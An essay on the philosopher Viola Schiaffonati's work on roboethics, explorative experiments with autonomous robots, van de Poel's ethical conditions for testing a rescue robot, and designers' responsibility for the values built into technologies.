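# Viola Schiaffonati on roboethics and teaching ethics to engineers

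## Who is Viola Schiaffonati, and what does roboethics mean in her work?

Viola Schiaffonati is an Italian philosopher of science and technology. She is full professor of logic and philosophy of science at Politecnico di Milano, where she works among computer engineers and roboticists in the Department of Electronics, Information and Bioengineering. She writes about what counts as an experiment when the thing being tested is a program or a robot, and about roboethics, the applied ethics of the people who design, build and use robots. Roboethics in this sense is distinct from programming moral rules into robots. Her main interest is autonomous robots, which operate without continuous human supervision, often in surroundings that their designers could not fully model. She has written much of this work with Francesco Amigoni, a roboticist in the same department.

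The two subjects are closely connected. If designers cannot fully predict what a robot will do among people, they have to find out partly by testing it near people, and the testing itself raises ethical questions.

### A philosopher among engineers

Schiaffonati graduated in philosophy from the Università degli Studi di Milano in April 1999. According to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), she joined Politecnico's Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Laboratory the same year, before starting a doctorate. Her doctorate, in philosophy of science, followed at Genoa in 2004. Between the two degrees, she spent a year at Berkeley and made the first of several visits to Stanford at the invitation of the philosopher Patrick Suppes. Several of her early papers with Amigoni are about software rather than philosophy. They describe Minerva, a system for organising museums.

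She became assistant professor at Politecnico in 2010 and associate professor in 2014. Online biographies disagree about what came next, mostly because they are old. In May 2021 she obtained the national qualification that Italian academics need for a full chair, but Schiaffonati's *CV Summary* (2024) still listed her as associate professor in April 2024, so her promotion to full professor came later. Two undated institutional pages now give her that rank. TU Wien's *Viola Schiaffonati*, which seems to be the newer, lists her as co-chair of the steering board of the Forum on Philosophy, Engineering and Technology and chair of META, Politecnico's group for the social sciences and humanities. Her own department's page, Politecnico di Milano's *Schiaffonati Viola*, lists her as a member of that board and one of META's three founders.

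Both pages also list her as chair of the ethics working group of the IDEA League, a network of European technical universities, and associate editor of the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics*. Only the department's page lists her as chair of Politecnico's Research Ethics Board, chair of the committee for its code of ethics and conduct, and director of a national laboratory on informatics and society. She may have given up these three posts, or the Viennese biography may be shorter.

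A 2009 paper by Amigoni, Reggiani and Schiaffonati, *An insightful comparison between experiments in mobile robotics and in science*, gives a fair idea of what a philosopher does in a robotics laboratory. It deals with a standard problem in the field. A robot that enters an unknown building has to draw a map and work out where it is on the map, and each task depends on the other. Roboticists had published many methods for doing this, nearly always with experiments. Amigoni, Reggiani and Schiaffonati picked 17 such papers, dating from 1991 to 2008, and examined what the experiments were for, what data they used and what they measured. They then compared the results with three principles that physicists follow so habitually that they rarely spell them out.

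The first is comparison. To compare new results with old ones, researchers need full documentation and an honest report of anything unexpected. An unexplained irregularity in the orbit of Uranus, for example, led astronomers to Neptune. Roboticists did compare their systems with rivals, but often without explaining how they had tuned the parameters. Most also seem to have rebuilt the rival system from its published description, although using the original code would have been a fairer test.

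The second principle requires results to be reproducible, meaning that other people can obtain them from the same starting conditions, and repeatable, meaning that they hold over many trials at different times and places. Two chemists' 1989 claim to have achieved nuclear fusion on a tabletop met neither requirement. Most of the sampled robotics papers reported tests in a single environment, often a university building. This also makes it hard to meet the third principle, justification, which requires the data to support the conclusions, because a team that tunes its system in its own corridors cannot tell whether its findings are about the system or the corridors.

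Together, the 17 papers covered all three principles, but hardly any single paper did. The sample was small and the authors chose it by judgement (one of the papers is Amigoni's own), so it shows the kinds of practice that existed but is weak evidence of how common each was.

Two of the problems they raised matter more for the later ethics than the survey does. One, which Amigoni and colleagues call a paradox, concerns how to show that a robot's map is accurate. Researchers compare the map with the "ground truth", the layout as known from an independent source, but nobody needs the robot's map where the ground truth is available. The robot has to work in places where it isn't, and researchers have no settled way of choosing test environments that would represent all the others. The paper is about method and doesn't discuss ethics, but the same difficulty arises in showing that a robot is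 harmless, because good behaviour in the places where engineers have tested it is limited evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

The other problem is theory. Physicists run experiments to confirm or refute a theory, or to find a new one, but the authors admitted that it is unclear what plays that role in robotics. Schiaffonati kept returning to this problem. In slides for a meeting of European computer scientists, Schiaffonati (2012) described experiments meant to understand how complex artifacts, "whose behavior is hardly predictable", work and interact with their environment. She later called these explorative experiments, and she and Amigoni applied to robots an ethical framework that Ibo van de Poel had developed for technologies that have not been used enough for anyone to judge their risks well. She also grew warier of borrowing from physics. Her chapter *Explorative Experiments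 and Digital Humanism* (2021) criticizes AI researchers for assuming that reproducibility is important without asking what it specifically means in their own field.

### Where roboethics came from

Gianmarco Veruggio, a roboticist at Italy's National Research Council in Genoa, coined the word "roboethics". It became official at the First International Symposium on Roboethics, held in Sanremo in early 2004. According to *Roboethics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2006), the organisers called on philosophers, jurists, sociologists and anthropologists to work with robot scientists to develop an ethics for designing, developing and using robots. The robotics society of the IEEE, the international engineers' association, created a technical committee on the subject that year. *Outreach initiative*, a page for the public by the robotics institute IRI, lists both the symposium and the committee's creation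 among the landmarks of the field.

In 2005 the European robotics research network EURON funded a project to draw up a "Roboethics Roadmap". Its contributors considered only developments they could foresee within about ten years, so they put off questions about robot consciousness, free will and rights as premature. They used "roboethics" to mean "the human ethics of the robots' designers, manufacturers and users", and left the artificial ethics of the robots for later.

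An anthropologist cited in the same article sorted roboticists by attitude. Some cared about long-term questions such as the gap between rich and poor countries, some cared about nearer ones such as help for the elderly, and others regarded their work as strictly technical and saw no moral responsibility in it. The last group is one reason for starting with people, because an ethics addressed to robots would not have challenged that group's view. Veruggio and Operto did not rule out ethical robots for good, but they thought society would need a well-rooted roboethics before anyone had the basis for putting an artificial ethics into a control system. Four years later, in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, Veruggio and Operto (2010) could cite a number of books on the subject.

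### Three senses of robot ethics

Amigoni and Schiaffonati adopted this definition in *Ethics for Robots as Experimental Technologies*, published in the March 2018 issue of IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine. They write that roboethics concerns the people who design and use robots, not any morality the robots might have. They place it among three things that "ethics in robotics" can mean: the moral rules or reasoning that engineers build into a robot, the ethics of its designers and users, and the ethics of how people treat the robot.

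The scheme goes back to the philosopher Peter Asaro, whose paper *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (2006) gives an example that helps to distinguish the senses. A robot dispenses drugs in a hospital. It normally serves whoever comes first, but in an epidemic, with stocks running low, it may have to rank patients by need. The ethics built into robots covers whether the robot can do that ranking, and by what principle. The ethics of designers and users covers who chose the principle, who checked it and who decided to install the machine. The ethics of how people treat robots covers whether the hospital's staff owe the robot any consideration, which is hardly a question for a drug dispenser.

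The case also shows how the three senses overlap. A robot that follows a rationing policy repeats a moral decision an institution has already made, so, as Asaro points out, people can challenge the policy and hold both the institution and the robot's maker accountable for it. He wanted a single framework for all three senses because he thought each raised the same underlying question of how to distribute moral responsibility among people and machines. He also warned that treating robots as moral agents too early would let people avoid responsibility for what they do through robots.

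Amigoni and Schiaffonati agree that the field should consider all three, but their own work focuses on the designers and users. They took this position as early as November 2005, when they contributed *Machine Ethics and Human Ethics: A Critical View* to a symposium on machine ethics held by AAAI (2005), the American AI association. Most of the other papers were about how to make machines ethical, but Amigoni and Schiaffonati objected to that project. They argued that even the most powerful computers are tools that people create and use, and not wholly independent subjects. They proposed extending traditional ethics to cover the behaviour of machines towards users and other machines, while keeping human beings at the centre.

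### The case for moral machines

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, and the philosopher Colin Allen make the best-known opposing case in their book *Moral machines*. They argue that as robots take on more responsibility, people must program them with moral decision-making abilities, "for our own safety". They call such systems artificial moral agents.

Allen, Wallach and Smit note in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006) that hundreds of engineers contribute to a modern machine, and that separate companies and teams build its parts. Often no one person or group can fully understand how the whole machine will respond to a complex flow of new inputs. It is good for engineers to become aware of the values they build in, but this isn't enough, because they often can't say what the system will do in a new situation. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach argues that if designers can anticipate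 every situation, they can program the right response to each, but a robot likely to meet circumstances they couldn't anticipate needs some explicit method of evaluating its options. The only alternative he sees is to stop autonomous robots from spreading into more activities.

Allen and colleagues have a more modest aim than the phrase "moral machine" suggests. They want machines that act as if they were moral agents, and they defer the question of whether a machine could be genuinely ethical. In one of their everyday examples, a credit card company's computer blocked Allen's card at a filling station because he had driven almost 2,000 miles without using it. That was a nuisance, but an automated medical system might one day refuse someone an operation in much the same way.

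The 2005 objection only partly succeeds against a position of this kind. It works against anyone who regards robots as independent moral subjects, but not against an engineer who agrees that a robot is a tool and wants it to take account of the harm it may do. On this point, Wallach and Allen seem to have the stronger argument.

Both sides start from the premise that designers of autonomous robots cannot foresee everything their machines will do. Wallach and Allen conclude that the machine must be able to judge for itself, while Amigoni and Schiaffonati conclude that people must introduce it gradually, watch what happens and change the design as they learn.

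The first inference has a gap. A module for moral judgement is one more component of a complex system, and its makers will find its verdicts in new situations no easier to predict than the rest of the system's behaviour, so someone still has to test it. It was also unclear how to build one. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes the book's finding that "top-down ethical theorizing", in which programmers derive decisions from principles, is "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions". Wallach thought in 2009 that the bottom-up alternative, in which a machine learns right and wrong from experience, was still far from matching what even very young children can do. Learning systems have improved greatly since, but better learning does not settle whose values a machine should have or who is responsible for the harm it does, and Allen and colleagues listed both questions as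 open. They also accepted that if artificial moral agents proved hard to develop or manage, humans should intervene more in machines' decisions.

Another worry is that unscrupulous people might tamper with a robot's ethics. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, the roboticist Winfield writes that he used to think the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks. By 2018 this worry had made him doubt that, at least for safety-critical machines such as driverless cars.

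Roboethics in Schiaffonati's sense also leaves a gap at the moment a machine must act. Suppose a driverless train loses its brakes, with five workers on one track and a child on the other, and nobody is close enough to intervene. If its designers gave it no way to weigh the two, they have still determined which track it will take, perhaps without noticing. Amigoni and Schiaffonati can fairly reply that the designers made that decision, which is exactly why the ethics of designers comes first. But this only establishes who must answer for the choice. It does not tell the designers what the train should do, and it leaves them responsible for a machine whose behaviour, everyone agrees, they can only partly predict.

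## How can robots be tested ethically when their behaviour is hard to predict?

In *Explorative Experiments*, Schiaffonati (2022) imagines a rescue team that wants to send several mobile robots into a damaged building where gas has leaked and people may be inside. The robots would explore the building and map where the victims are. With long-range sensors, they can communicate over greater distances but move very slowly. With short-range sensors, they move faster but can communicate only when they are closer together. Which set-up will find the victims sooner?

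There is no established method for predicting whether speed or range will help the robots more before they enter a building. The team could guess that speed helps where there are many small rooms and range helps in a large hall, but it needs the robots because it doesn't know what state the building is in. Schiaffonati calls this severe uncertainty, meaning that people know too little to put reliable probabilities on what might happen.

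Schiaffonati (2015), in *Stretching the Traditional Notion of Experiment in Computing*, gives a simpler case, in which a robot designed to steer around straight-sided obstacles meets a round one. The robot may choose the wrong manoeuvre, its software may contain a bug, or its wheels may slip on the floor. Ordinary software testing will catch some of these faults, but engineers developed it for programs that run in controlled surroundings, and they can hardly list in advance the real-world features that their model leaves out.

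The usual ways of dealing with this unpredictability have limits. Trial and error is no use for a flying robot that cannot survive many collisions. Simulation avoids damaging the robot, but roboticists often can't explain why a simulated result carries over to the real world. Laboratories are tidier than the places where the robots will work. Amigoni and others have begun to develop methods for predicting how a robot will perform somewhere new, though in 2022 Schiaffonati thought these were still at an early stage.

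She also makes the stronger claim that the difficulty is intrinsic to such settings, so better techniques would not remove it. This is convincing for disaster sites, where debris can lie in almost any arrangement, but less so for a warehouse, whose owner can keep the floor clear and the shelves in fixed places.

### What machine learning changes

In older AI, a designer wrote an explicit description of the relevant part of the world, such as the rules of chess and the position of the pieces, and the program reasoned from it. If the program played badly, the designer could make an informed correction.

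With machine learning, the designer chooses only a family of models, such as neural networks, and an algorithm builds the model from data. Schiaffonati argues that this increases the uncertainty, because the designer cannot fully understand why the model gives one answer rather than another. Corrections become mostly trial and error. The designer does less work at the start and more at the end, trying to interpret what the system does.

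Her example is place-recognition software intended for autonomous vehicles. Researchers learned only by running experiments that some networks trained to categorise scenes did this better than networks trained to recognise objects. The result was harmless and, with hindsight, not very surprising, so it is fairly weak evidence of unpredictability. Still, the researchers were comparing components for a vehicle without knowing beforehand which would work better.

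Rahwan and colleagues proposed in 2019 that researchers study machines whose behaviour is hard to predict with the methods of the behavioural sciences, much as they study animals. Schiaffonati wants a method specific to engineering instead, because a robot has a purpose and the people testing it need to know how well it serves that purpose.

### Explorative experiments

Schiaffonati calls this method the explorative experiment. It tests what an artifact can do when no theory can predict the result and only partial control is possible in advance. She chose "explorative" because philosophers of science already used "exploratory" for a slightly different kind of research, the study of nature without a guiding theory, as in early work on electromagnetism.

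Engineers test a robot against the function they built it for. This purpose lets them call a rescue robot good or bad, whereas a physicist can't say this of an electron. They can compare the number of victims the robot located in a given time with the number who were there. Schiaffonati borrows from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson the idea of a "directly action-guiding" experiment, which tries out a method that people could later use outside the experiment to achieve something they want. Examples include a trial of a painkiller and a series of tests in which engineers tune a robot until it works properly with an elderly person at home.

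In a controlled experiment, the researcher states a hypothesis, decides which factors to vary and stays outside the system under study. Testing a robot in a collapsed building does not quite meet any of these conditions. The experimenter is usually the designer, the hypothesis may be vague, and some of the important factors become known only once the robot is inside. Control therefore comes partly after the robot is in use, which Schiaffonati calls "a posteriori".

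Schiaffonati disagrees here with van de Poel, who accepts that an experiment may be uncontrolled so long as somebody intervenes and aims to learn from the result. She replies that control distinguishes experiments from other kinds of investigation, so some of it must remain. In her account, the experimenters still set the questions, organise the robot's behaviour for the test, and measure and explain what happened. This makes the test systematic, but to protect people near the robot, the experimenters must also be able to intervene. The philosopher Peter Kroes argues in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* (2015) that if introducing a technology really is an experiment, people should be able to watch its effects closely and, in principle, stop it.

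Some evidence suggests that roboticists already work this way. In *Explorative Experiments in Autonomous Robotics*, Amigoni and Schiaffonati examined 11 papers that had won awards at two large robotics conferences between 2010 and 2015. They found almost nothing that fully qualified as a controlled experiment. Researchers were adjusting parameters to see what changed, checking hunches, looking for clues about why a system behaved as it did, and trying robots in situations outside the original design. One team had a robot help a person lift a table and observed what happened when the person paused halfway. Another tested a food-handling robot on tofu, which had not been part of its training. These papers show that leading researchers were running such tests, though 11 prize winners are not enough to establish how common the tests are.

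### Anticipation, precaution and gradual introduction

Testing a robot raises ethical questions when people are near it. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its social risks and benefits straightforwardly. A new bridge of a known design is not experimental. After more than fifty years, nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects, but storing its waste for up to 10,000 years still is. Amigoni and Schiaffonati (2018), in *Ethics for robots as experimental technologies*, apply the idea to robotics, chiefly to autonomous robots in unstructured surroundings. Industrial robots in controlled settings raise less uncertainty.

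Anyone trying to govern an experimental technology faces the control dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, people can still change the technology but don't know how it will affect society. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is difficult. European biofuels policy is an example. The European Union promoted first-generation biofuels as a green technology but later found them controversial (Doorn, Spruit and Robaey, 2016, *Editors' Overview*). By then, many member states had an economic interest in them and fiercely resisted a change of policy.

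One response is to anticipate problems and design them out. Amigoni and Schiaffonati's example is IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), a set of guidelines for autonomous and intelligent systems produced by an initiative of which Schiaffonati has been a member. The two argue that anticipation is often insufficient for robots, because their interactions with people and places are so hard to model, and that engineers should combine it with exploration. Van de Poel adds that anticipation can direct attention to the wrong things. People worried about nanotechnology spent time on "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny self-copying robots consume the planet, although the scenario's inventor came to think other concerns deserved more attention.

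Another response is to apply the precautionary principle. In her 2022 paper, Schiaffonati objects that this would stop any technology whose impact is uncertain. That is a real drawback if the technology might save lives, but her objection only works against the strictest form of the principle. A milder form that allowed trials but limited their size until more was known would be much like her own proposal.

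She and Amigoni favour gradual introduction, or incrementalism, in which engineers move in small steps from laboratory mock-ups to real settings. Van de Poel traces the idea to the political thought of Karl Popper, who wanted reformers to experiment on a limited part of society and learn from their errors, and Charles Lindblom, who thought governments could rarely do better than "muddle through".

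### Sixteen conditions for a rescue robot

Small steps can still hurt people, so van de Poel set out conditions for taking them responsibly. He sorted the requirements of three codes for research on human beings (the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the American Common Rule) under the four bioethical principles of avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and being just. He then rewrote the requirements for technology, where risks may be unknown and may affect whole communities. The table below summarises his sixteen conditions and what Schiaffonati takes each to mean for a rescue robot.

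| Condition | For a rescue robot |
|---|---|
| **Avoiding harm** | |
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn the risks and benefits | Test in laboratories and controlled settings first |
| 2. Monitor data and risks while respecting privacy | An operator watches constantly; victims' privacy needs new safeguards |
| 3. Be able and willing to adapt or stop | Fit a large red stop button |
| 4. Contain risks as far as is reasonable | Use soft outer materials on robots that handle victims |
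| 5. Scale up deliberately | Begin in small buildings without victims |
| 6. Stay flexible and avoid lock-in | Don't keep a wheeled robot where a flying one would work better, although switching is costly |
| 7. Don't undermine resilience | Allow for victims being less able to cope than trained operators |
| **Doing good** | |
| 8. Reasonable to expect social benefits | Save more lives or protect rescuers better |
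| 9. Distribute responsibilities clearly | Separate trained experimenters from subjects and assign each stage |
| **Autonomy and justice** | |
| 10. Inform the subjects | Use lights and sounds to signal the robot's presence |
| 11. Obtain approval from a democratically legitimate body | Seek collective approval, which is easier to get than each victim's consent |
| 12. Let subjects influence the experiment | Involve former victims in planning |
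| 13. Let subjects withdraw | A conscious victim may refuse to let a robot carry them |
| 14. Exclude vulnerable subjects, protect them further or make sure they particularly benefit | Victims are highly vulnerable, but the robots are for them |
| 15. Share hazards and benefits fairly | Check the order in which the robot reports victims to rescuers |
| 16. Make harm reversible or compensate for it | Arrange payments similar to insurance |

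A stop button works only if someone is watching and the signal reaches the robot. In the gas-leak building, the robots go where people cannot safely follow, and the faster set-up has the shorter communication range, so a team that prefers speed may find it harder to stop a robot remotely. Stopping can also be unsafe, for example if a robot halts while carrying an injured person through gas. The condition allows engineers to adapt the experiment instead of stopping it, so they would need to design a safe way to break off each task as well as a stop button.

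Scaling up gradually is the condition that best reflects the proposal as a whole. The team uses the robots in small buildings without victims, then in larger areas, with victims and under more varied conditions. But Schiaffonati also argues that designers struggle to foresee how a robot will perform in settings even slightly different from those where they tested it. If so, success in an empty building is modest evidence of success in a crowded one, and the first deployment with real victims remains risky. Van de Poel gives the condition two purposes, preventing large-scale harm and learning more. Gradual steps are still worth taking for the first purpose, because they limit how many people a surprise can hurt. For the second, Schiaffonati's argument suggests that each step will teach the team less about the next than it might hope.

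Informed consent fails altogether. Van de Poel already doubted that it suited new technologies, since engineers may be unable to identify everyone affected and may lack the information a person would need to consent. Requiring everyone's agreement would also give each individual a veto, however large the benefit to others. In an emergency, a trapped or unconscious person cannot read a consent form either. The lights and sounds in Schiaffonati's version are useful for alerting victims to the robot's presence, but they do not give victims a way to consent.

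Because individual consent is weak in a rescue, the experiment has to rely on collective approval. Van de Poel saw the danger that a majority might impose sacrifices on a few, and he relied on the remaining conditions to prevent it, including the subjects' right to influence the experiment and to withdraw. These two safeguards are weak in a rescue for the same reason that consent is, since future victims can influence the experiment only through former victims, and an unconscious person cannot refuse. The protection for vulnerable people doesn't fully solve this problem, because one way to satisfy it is to show that they particularly benefit, and the experiment is partly meant to find out whether victims benefit.

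### Who judges the robot, and who decides?

Scientists try to keep experimenters independent of what they study so that hopes and prejudices don't bias the results. Schiaffonati accepts that explorative experiments lack this protection. She explains that designers have to test their own robots because even they cannot predict what a complex machine will do in a complex environment. This is a good reason for designers to run the tests, but not for them alone to judge the results.

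In the survey of prize-winning papers, Amigoni and Schiaffonati observed that most papers described only the final, successful tests in detail and just hinted at the repeated rounds of testing and redesign. They also warned that explorative experiments are hard to repeat and reproduce, which could lead to over-optimistic interpretations, and they left this problem for later work. Over-optimism about a robot that carries injured people could put those people in danger.

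The sixteen conditions do not clearly require the designer and the evaluator to be different people. The most relevant is the ninth, on responsibilities, which Schiaffonati and van de Poel read differently. Schiaffonati takes it to require a sharp distinction between scientifically trained experimenters and their subjects. Van de Poel wrote it because he thought such experiments have no trained experimenter who can be clearly identified. Engineers, companies and governments all take part, so someone has to settle who does what. Neither reading requires the evaluator to be independent of the designer. The body that approves the experiment could insist on this, and adding it to the framework would make the framework stronger.

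Amigoni and Schiaffonati's 2018 article sets aside cases in which non-technical people help to evaluate the robot. Yet van de Poel's twelfth condition gives subjects a say in evaluating the experiment, as well as in setting it up and stopping it. The two are compatible if the article excludes these cases only because it is discussing engineering method, while the ethical conditions cover the robot's whole introduction into society. By 2022, Schiaffonati was suggesting that former victims help to define the experiments, which fits the condition better. But if explorative experiments are to supply the knowledge on which ethical decisions rest, the people at risk should also have a say in what counts as a good result, because they may not choose the robot that finds the most victims per minute.

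Wider participation doesn't guarantee much influence. De Pagter (2023) describes working as an ethicist in a project to "democratize" collaborative robots (industrial arms that work beside people) by opening them up to lay users. The team took its social aims seriously but had defined most of the project's values before de Pagter joined. Former victims could easily have as little influence if engineers consulted them after choosing the robot and the measure of success.

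The conditions can also conflict. Suppose the team from the gas leak has tested its robots only in empty buildings when the emergency call comes. Scaling up deliberately would mean waiting, but the expected benefit of sending the robots in now is saving the people inside. Or suppose a conscious victim refuses the robot and no human rescuer can reach the room. Van de Poel treats every condition as binding unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and he says the list is "not intended as a checklist". He expects public debate to settle such questions but leaves how to organise that debate to another article. Schiaffonati also calls the conditions provisional and does not rank them.

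Other researchers would make at least one condition absolute. Doorn and colleagues report that Jan Bergen, writing on the burial of nuclear waste, considers an experiment responsible only if people can stop it and undo its consequences. Van de Poel accepts compensation where harm is irreversible. His version is more workable for rescue robots, since Bergen's, taken strictly, would rule out any trial in which a robot might fatally injure someone, even someone likely to die without the robot's help. But under van de Poel's version, a team could treat a payment to the family as meeting the condition, so preventing the death depends more on the other conditions.

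The framework is also used outside robotics. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* (2023) applies it to AI at work, and Lotte Asveld's *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* (2016) draws on van de Poel's approach to study biofuels. Asveld emphasises moral learning, by which she means finding out through experience how people's values work in practice and how the balance between them may change. A rescue service might use moral learning to improve its priorities from one deployment to the next.

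Schiaffonati's own application of the sixteen conditions is still a worked example, with no account of a rescue team following them in a real trial. In *Explorative Experiments and Digital Humanism*, she concedes that how best to adopt the explorative approach in practice remains an open problem. A rescue team about to enter a gas-filled building has no time for public debate, so the approving body would have to decide beforehand which conditions could be relaxed and under what circumstances, before anyone had much experience with the robots.

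## What are the designers of autonomous systems responsible for?

A rescue team can apply van de Poel's conditions only once it has a robot to test. By then, engineers have decided what the robot senses, which victims it reports first and what its operator can see. Schiaffonati discusses engineers' responsibility for these decisions in her public talks.

She gives the fullest version in *Ethics and Responsible Design*, her slides for a 2023 summer school in Vienna. A shorter Italian talk, *Etica e IA*, has the same core and a subtitle that means "from passive to active responsibility". She probably gave it in Milan on 14 November 2019. Her slides are undated, but the Italian computing association AICA, whose magazine she edits, hosts them with another speaker's slides that carry that date, Patrignani (2019), *La tecnologia non e' un destino*. LineaEDP's *AICA lancia la community D-AVENGERS*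 also announced an AICA event on the ethics of AI for that day. The venue was probably Bocconi University, where the event series had met a month earlier, according to LineaEDP's *AI e macchine intelligenti*.

Schiaffonati takes most of the concepts in the talks from other people, chiefly Langdon Winner, Bruno Latour, James Moor and Peter-Paul Verbeek, and she credits them. She combines their ideas into an argument about AI designers and adds a recurring theme from her own work on robots, the uncertainty about new technologies.

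### Values in bridges, harvesters and booking systems

The argument starts from the claim that artifacts are not morally or politically neutral. Winner argued this in a 1980 paper, "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" His best-known example is Robert Moses, the official who built many of New York's roads, parks and bridges. Drawing on Robert Caro's biography, Winner wrote that Moses had the overpasses on Long Island's parkways built too low for buses. This made the public park at Jones Beach harder to reach for poor and Black people, who normally relied on public transport, than for white people with cars. Schiaffonati opens her Vienna slides with these bridges, and La Forgia (2021), a set of student notes, lists an earlier lecture of hers under the title of Winner's paper.

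The story may be wrong about the bridges' purpose. The sociologist Bernward Joerges objected in 1999 that regulations already barred buses from the parkways, so Moses did not need low bridges to keep them out. This makes the height of the bridges weak evidence of what Moses intended, although it doesn't clear him of prejudice, and a bridge is harder to change than a traffic rule. Schiaffonati presents the deliberate exclusion as fact and doesn't mention the dispute in *For a New Culture of Technological Design*, an essay for Vienna's Institute for Human Sciences (IWM), where she was a fellow in June 2024.

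Her argument doesn't depend on the Moses example. The same essay describes how mechanical harvesters changed social relationships in Californian tomato farming, although nobody designed them to do so. If a machine can have such effects without anyone intending them, checking whether its designers had good motives isn't enough.

With software, people may not notice the values at all. Moor, a philosopher, wrote in 1985 that someone can know a computer's inputs and outputs well and be "only dimly aware of the internal processing". He called this the invisibility factor and thought that it often left people without policies for how to use computers. It takes three forms:

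- **Invisible abuse** is the deliberate use of hidden operations to do wrong. Moor's example is a programmer who realised he could steal excess interest from a bank.
- **Invisible programming values** are preferences that programmers build into a system and users cannot see. SABRE, a reservation system promoted by American Airlines, sometimes suggested one of the airline's own flights when a better one was available.
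- **Invisible complex calculation** is computing on a scale that people cannot follow, even if they understand the program.

SABRE is a better example than the bridges for Schiaffonati's purposes. Programmers could have written a reservation service in many ways, so the preference for one airline was a choice, and people booking flights would see the suggestion but not the preference behind it. SABRE's makers could have found that preference, disclosed it or removed it. Machine learning makes such preferences harder to find, and therefore harder to disclose.

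### From blame to active responsibility

Schiaffonati then turns to technological mediation, the way a technology in use shapes what its users do and perceive. Latour's example of shaping action is the speed bump, to which a town delegates the decision about how fast people should drive. Schiaffonati's example of shaping perception is the ultrasound scan, which shows the fetus apart from the woman's body and so encourages people to see it as a separate being. The scan also makes the fetus a possible patient and turns pregnancy into a series of choices. It may encourage abortion, because parents want to prevent suffering, or discourage it, because seeing the fetus creates an emotional bond. An engineer who only wanted to produce a clear picture would still have contributed to both effects.

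Schiaffonati concludes that morality is partly "a matter of things" and, following Verbeek, that people and artifacts make moral decisions jointly. She and Amigoni argued in 2005 that computers are tools and not independent subjects. The two positions are compatible if an artifact can affect what people do without being responsible for it. For example, a speed bump slows drivers down, but the town is responsible for putting it there.

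If technologies shape behaviour anyway, designers can try to shape it well. Verbeek uses the term "moralizing technology" for deliberately designing a technology to influence its users' moral actions and decisions. A metro barrier, for instance, makes people buy a ticket before they travel.

Designers who have this influence need to consider active as well as passive responsibility. Passive responsibility means being held accountable after something bad has happened, and Schiaffonati describes it as reconstructing the chain of responsibility. Active responsibility, a concept she takes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, means acting beforehand to prevent a technology's bad effects and bring about good ones. If a driverless car hits a cyclist, investigators trying to establish who was at fault are dealing with passive responsibility. The engineers who considered years earlier how the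 car would detect cyclists in the rain were exercising active responsibility.

Value sensitive design is her main example of how to do this. Its proponents, including Batya Friedman and Jeroen van den Hoven, treat moral values as design requirements, like cost and speed. For a booking system, fairness between airlines might become a requirement to rank flights only by price, duration or another criterion the traveller has chosen. Engineers could then test the ranking as they test how quickly the system responds.

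Most values are harder to turn into a test, and some conflict with each other. More cameras on a rescue robot may help it find victims but also record them at their most vulnerable. A list of requirements doesn't settle how much privacy to give up for a faster search. In the Italian talk, Schiaffonati defines ethics as systematic reflection on what is moral and warns that it isn't an instruction manual.

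### The breath-lock and the showerhead

Schiaffonati uses two classroom cases to test whether people want technologies of this kind. In the first, a car analyses the driver's breath to prevent drunk driving. She asks her audience who would buy it, and why, if it cost no more than an ordinary car and worked perfectly. In the second, an inexpensive showerhead learns its owner's habits and regulates the flow, saving half the water the owner uses each day.

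These assumptions remove the easiest reasons for refusing. Anyone who still says no probably objects to the steering itself, and she lists several such objections. Her slides don't attribute them, and she may have taken them from Verbeek or from the textbook by van de Poel and Royakkers that she also cites.

One objection to such devices is that they reduce people's autonomy, which people may feel as a threat to their dignity. This seems weak as an objection to the breath-lock in general, since nobody is entitled to endanger others by driving drunk. It is stronger in unusual cases, such as when someone slightly over the limit needs to take an injured child to hospital and no ambulance can come. A judge could excuse that driver afterwards, but the lock would keep the car from starting. Assuming that the lock works perfectly hides this problem, because a device can measure alcohol perfectly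 and still stop a journey that someone ought to make. Designers could add an emergency override that records its use, though some drunk drivers would abuse it.

Verbeek's account of mediation suggests the reply that technology influences every choice. An ordinary car already makes it easy to drive drunk, so rejecting the breath-lock doesn't leave the driver uninfluenced. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks the ordinary car is neutral, but it doesn't justify any particular device, since one could defend a low bridge with the same argument.

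Schiaffonati also raises the risk of moral laziness. A driver who relies on the lock might stop planning how to get home after a party, then borrow a car that has no lock. She gives no evidence of how often this happens, and it would have to happen very often to outweigh the drunk-driving crashes the lock prevents. The worry is more convincing for the showerhead, because saving water depends on many small decisions around the house, and someone who has left one of them to a device may pay less attention to the others.

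The last objection is that technicians end up ruling in place of elected governments. Laws restrict freedom too, but in a democracy citizens have a say in making them, while they usually have no say in how technologies are designed. Schiaffonati tells her audience to notice how the two cases differ here but doesn't explain the difference. Presumably she means that legislatures have already banned drunk driving, so the lock enforces a public decision, whereas the showerhead's manufacturer decides for itself how much water is enough. The manufacturer has little power over people as long as they can buy a different showerhead, but much more if landlords install the device in every flat or all its competitors adopt the same limit.

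### Who chooses the values?

Schiaffonati replies that designers may build values into technologies only through transparent, publicly discussed processes. She adds that users and citizens should know who decides which values go into a technology, and that policymakers should help shape technologies early instead of only regulating finished ones. The Italian talk presents this division of roles as a way to overturn the dominant paradigm.

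Transparency and public debate solve different problems. If American Airlines had disclosed SABRE's bias, travellers could have distrusted its suggestions, but the ranking would still have favoured one company. A public debate might have produced a fairer rule. The talks leave open who would organise such a debate, who would decide if people still disagreed, and whether the company would have to accept the result. Design teams generally lack the procedures that legislatures have for settling these questions. A showerhead sold worldwide would also need to satisfy people in both rainy and drought-stricken countries, who may reasonably want different limits.

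Her proposal is attractive mainly because involving policymakers early would give elected officials some say while the design can still change. But a regulator who helped design a product may be reluctant to find fault with it later, so the officials who regulate it would need to be different from those who helped design it.

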